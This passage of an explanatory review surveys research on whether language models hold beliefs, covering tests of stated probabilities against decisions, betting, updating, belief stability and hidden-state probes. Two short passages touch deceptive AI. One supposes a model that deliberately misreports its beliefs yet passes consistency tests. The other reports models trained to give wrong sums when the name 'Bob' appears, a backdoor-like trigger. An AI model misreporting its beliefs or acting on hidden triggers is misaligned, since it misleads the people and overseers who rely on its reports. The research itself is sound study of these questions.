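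Weaker models also had trouble applying the rules. The fitted curves show how strong a model's belief is when it switches from no to yes, which should match the threshold in the prompt. Of the three models the researchers examined in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to matching it. For weaker models, the switching point depended on the framing, and they often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. This reluctance to bet could be a reasonable dislike of risk, though.

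Smolin and Wilder conclude that even the weaker models have something like degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. The answers rise and fall together, but the number a model outputs may not be the one it compares with the threshold.

### One model, several beliefs

A model that reasons in writing before answering may reach a different view each time. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases on each subject without giving a number. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per case, then asked for a probability five times after each one. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities stated for a case.

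By the formula for correlated errors, averaging five answers that follow the same reasoning leaves 60% of a single answer's variance, while averaging five that each come from separate reasoning leaves 20%.

Whether this variation is just noise depends on whose belief the researcher wants to measure. Averaging over different lines of reasoning gives a better estimate of a belief held by the model as a whole, but the average may not match what the model believes in any particular conversation. Both views have some support. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, but predictions were generally better when the answer and the decision followed the same reasoning.

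### When actions don't match stated beliefs

Other tests found larger gaps between models' stated probabilities and their actions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for the probabilities of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probabilities and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it when the market's probability is 40%. No model chose the side favored by its own probability in more than 79% of bets, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in more than half.

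The models' bets weren't random. They largely went the same way when Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximizing money to maximizing its logarithm, which rewards caution. Most of the models could also bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin. Seeing the market's probability may have shifted the models' estimates, but that doesn't easily explain the result. A model that moved from 60% partway toward the market's 40% should still bet on the event, only with less money.

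The models also updated poorly on evidence. They estimated the chance that a patient had diabetes from some of the patient's measurements, then again after seeing the rest. Pal and colleagues compared the second estimate with the one obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the model's other answers. The typical gap was about 24 to 50 percentage points. The second estimate also generally predicted the actual diagnosis less accurately than the first, although it used more information.

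Some of these mismatches may come from the readings. In a third test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and measured whether they defended their more confident answers more often. A score of 1 means that they always did, and −1 means the reverse. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when confidence was measured by agreement among samples and −0.89 when it was measured by word probabilities. The model's behavior therefore looks fairly consistent or almost perfectly backwards, depending on which weak predictor is used to measure its belief.

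The results differ from Smolin and Wilder's partly because the two studies measure success differently. Suppose a model always switches from no to yes at a belief of 50%, even when the prompt sets the threshold at 5%. Its decisions are easy to predict from its belief, so it does well when the researchers fit the switching point from data, but it would do badly in a test of whether it takes the best action. The studies also used different models. Pal and colleagues' were from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest in the later study were much newer.

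*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes such a mismatch. Models' stated confidence helped predict whether they were right, but most models kept answering even when the penalty for an error was high enough that they should have declined. Using their stated confidence to decide when to decline would have avoided large losses. The models seem to register their uncertainty but fail to act on it appropriately.

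### Do models know more than they say?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test stated beliefs without assuming anything about a model's preferences. They gave four models information about patients and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or decline to say.

Their main test is whether the stated probability captures all the information the model has about the patient's condition. Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for each of 200 patients, diagnoses the disease in 100 of them and rules it out in the other 100. If the stated probability were the model's whole belief, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If 45 people in the first group have the disease and only 15 in the second do, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probability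 left out.

All 16 combinations of model and disease failed the strict form of this test, though by varying amounts. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but only by 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. On a second test, which checks whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises, nine combinations clearly passed and one clearly failed.

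A model can fail the main test without having two conflicting beliefs. If its stated probability is a noisy report of a single belief, a decision based on the same belief will add information, just as a second measurement would. Combining several answers should then reduce the problem. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on their latent belief and found that little information was missing for highly capable models. But they had inferred the belief from all 16 answers, including the decision under test, so their method guaranteed some of that improvement.

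Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were coherent by comparing each one with the average implied by the model's answers about different groups of patients. They found substantial inconsistencies, and the models whose decisions best matched their stated beliefs weren't necessarily the most coherent. Coherence and use are therefore separate standards in practice as well as in theory, and a training method that improves one may not improve the other.

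Passing the tests wouldn't prove that a stated probability is sincere. Yamin and colleagues show that a model meets both conditions exactly when its behavior matches that of some roughly rational decision-maker who really holds the stated belief. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs, and consistently acted as if the reports were true, could also meet both conditions.

### Beliefs that hold up next to other beliefs

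We also expect beliefs to last. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether stability over time should be a fifth standard, but Dies and colleagues have since proposed a way to measure something related. They define the stability of a belief $P$ as

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x \text{ tested}}$$

To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, the researchers feed the model the sentence "Given $x$, $P$" and apply a probe to its hidden states. They do this for every statement $x$, other than $P$, that the model doesn't disbelieve. The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classifies as beliefs. If $P$ is a belief and $\Pr(P \mid x)$ is above $t$ for 170 of 200 statements $x$, the stability of $P$ is 0.85.

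They tried this on 12 models with statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. How strongly a model held a belief accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually fragile across different models, which suggests that the measure isn't just noise. But this agreement could still come from something about the sentences or the probes, since all the models were tested on the same statements.

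The measure also has some connection to behavior. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that a model held about equally strongly but that differed in stability, then challenged the model three times about each. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, and the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one.

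This is weak evidence, but it connects a reading of hidden states to a model's later answers under pressure. It doesn't establish use in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, because the researchers didn't change the hidden states. Stability also isn't always desirable, since a false belief that survives every objection would get a perfect score.

### What behavior shows about hidden states

Smolin and Wilder don't read hidden states or claim that their latent belief exists inside the model. At least three processes could produce their results. The model might compute an estimate in its hidden states and use it to answer every prompt. It might work out the estimate again in its written reasoning each time, since it was instructed to reason before answering. Or each prompt might trigger a different rule, with all the rules depending on the same facts, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

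The success with unseen framings and subjects is some evidence against separate rules, which would have to agree very closely by chance or through similar training. It doesn't help much in choosing between hidden states and written reasoning. Sampled reasoning explains half the variation, which suggests that the written text is partly responsible, at least in the two models tested.

An interpretationist can accept any of these explanations, because in each case one number predicts the model's actions. The difference matters more to someone who plans to use probes. If a model forms its estimate only while writing, a probe applied to the question alone may detect nothing, even though the model's decisions are orderly.

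A model's behavior and its hidden states can also suggest different beliefs. Mallen and colleagues trained models to accept wrong sums when the name "Bob" appeared, but probes of their hidden states could still often recover the right answers. A latent belief fitted only to the answers given when "Bob" appears would presumably be the wrong sum. An interpretationist could reply that these models answer correctly when the name is "Alice", so a wider range of actions would reveal what they know. This reply would be little help with a model that behaved as if it held a false belief in every situation researchers had thought to test.

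If information in the hidden states never affected the model's actions, neither view would count it as a belief. Interpretationists could not use it to explain the model's behavior, and it would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. Even a very accurate probe could be reading information of this kind.

The standard of use is especially hard to apply to a combined prediction, because the merged number exists only in the researcher's calculation and the model can't use it directly. The model could, however, use whatever information the separate probes have in common. To test this with Hess and Levine's 40 layers, a researcher would have to change the hidden states along many directions at once and check whether the model's answers and decisions changed as the merged credence predicts. Changing a single direction might have little effect if the others still carried the same information,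 so a negative result for one probe wouldn't show that the model doesn't use that information.
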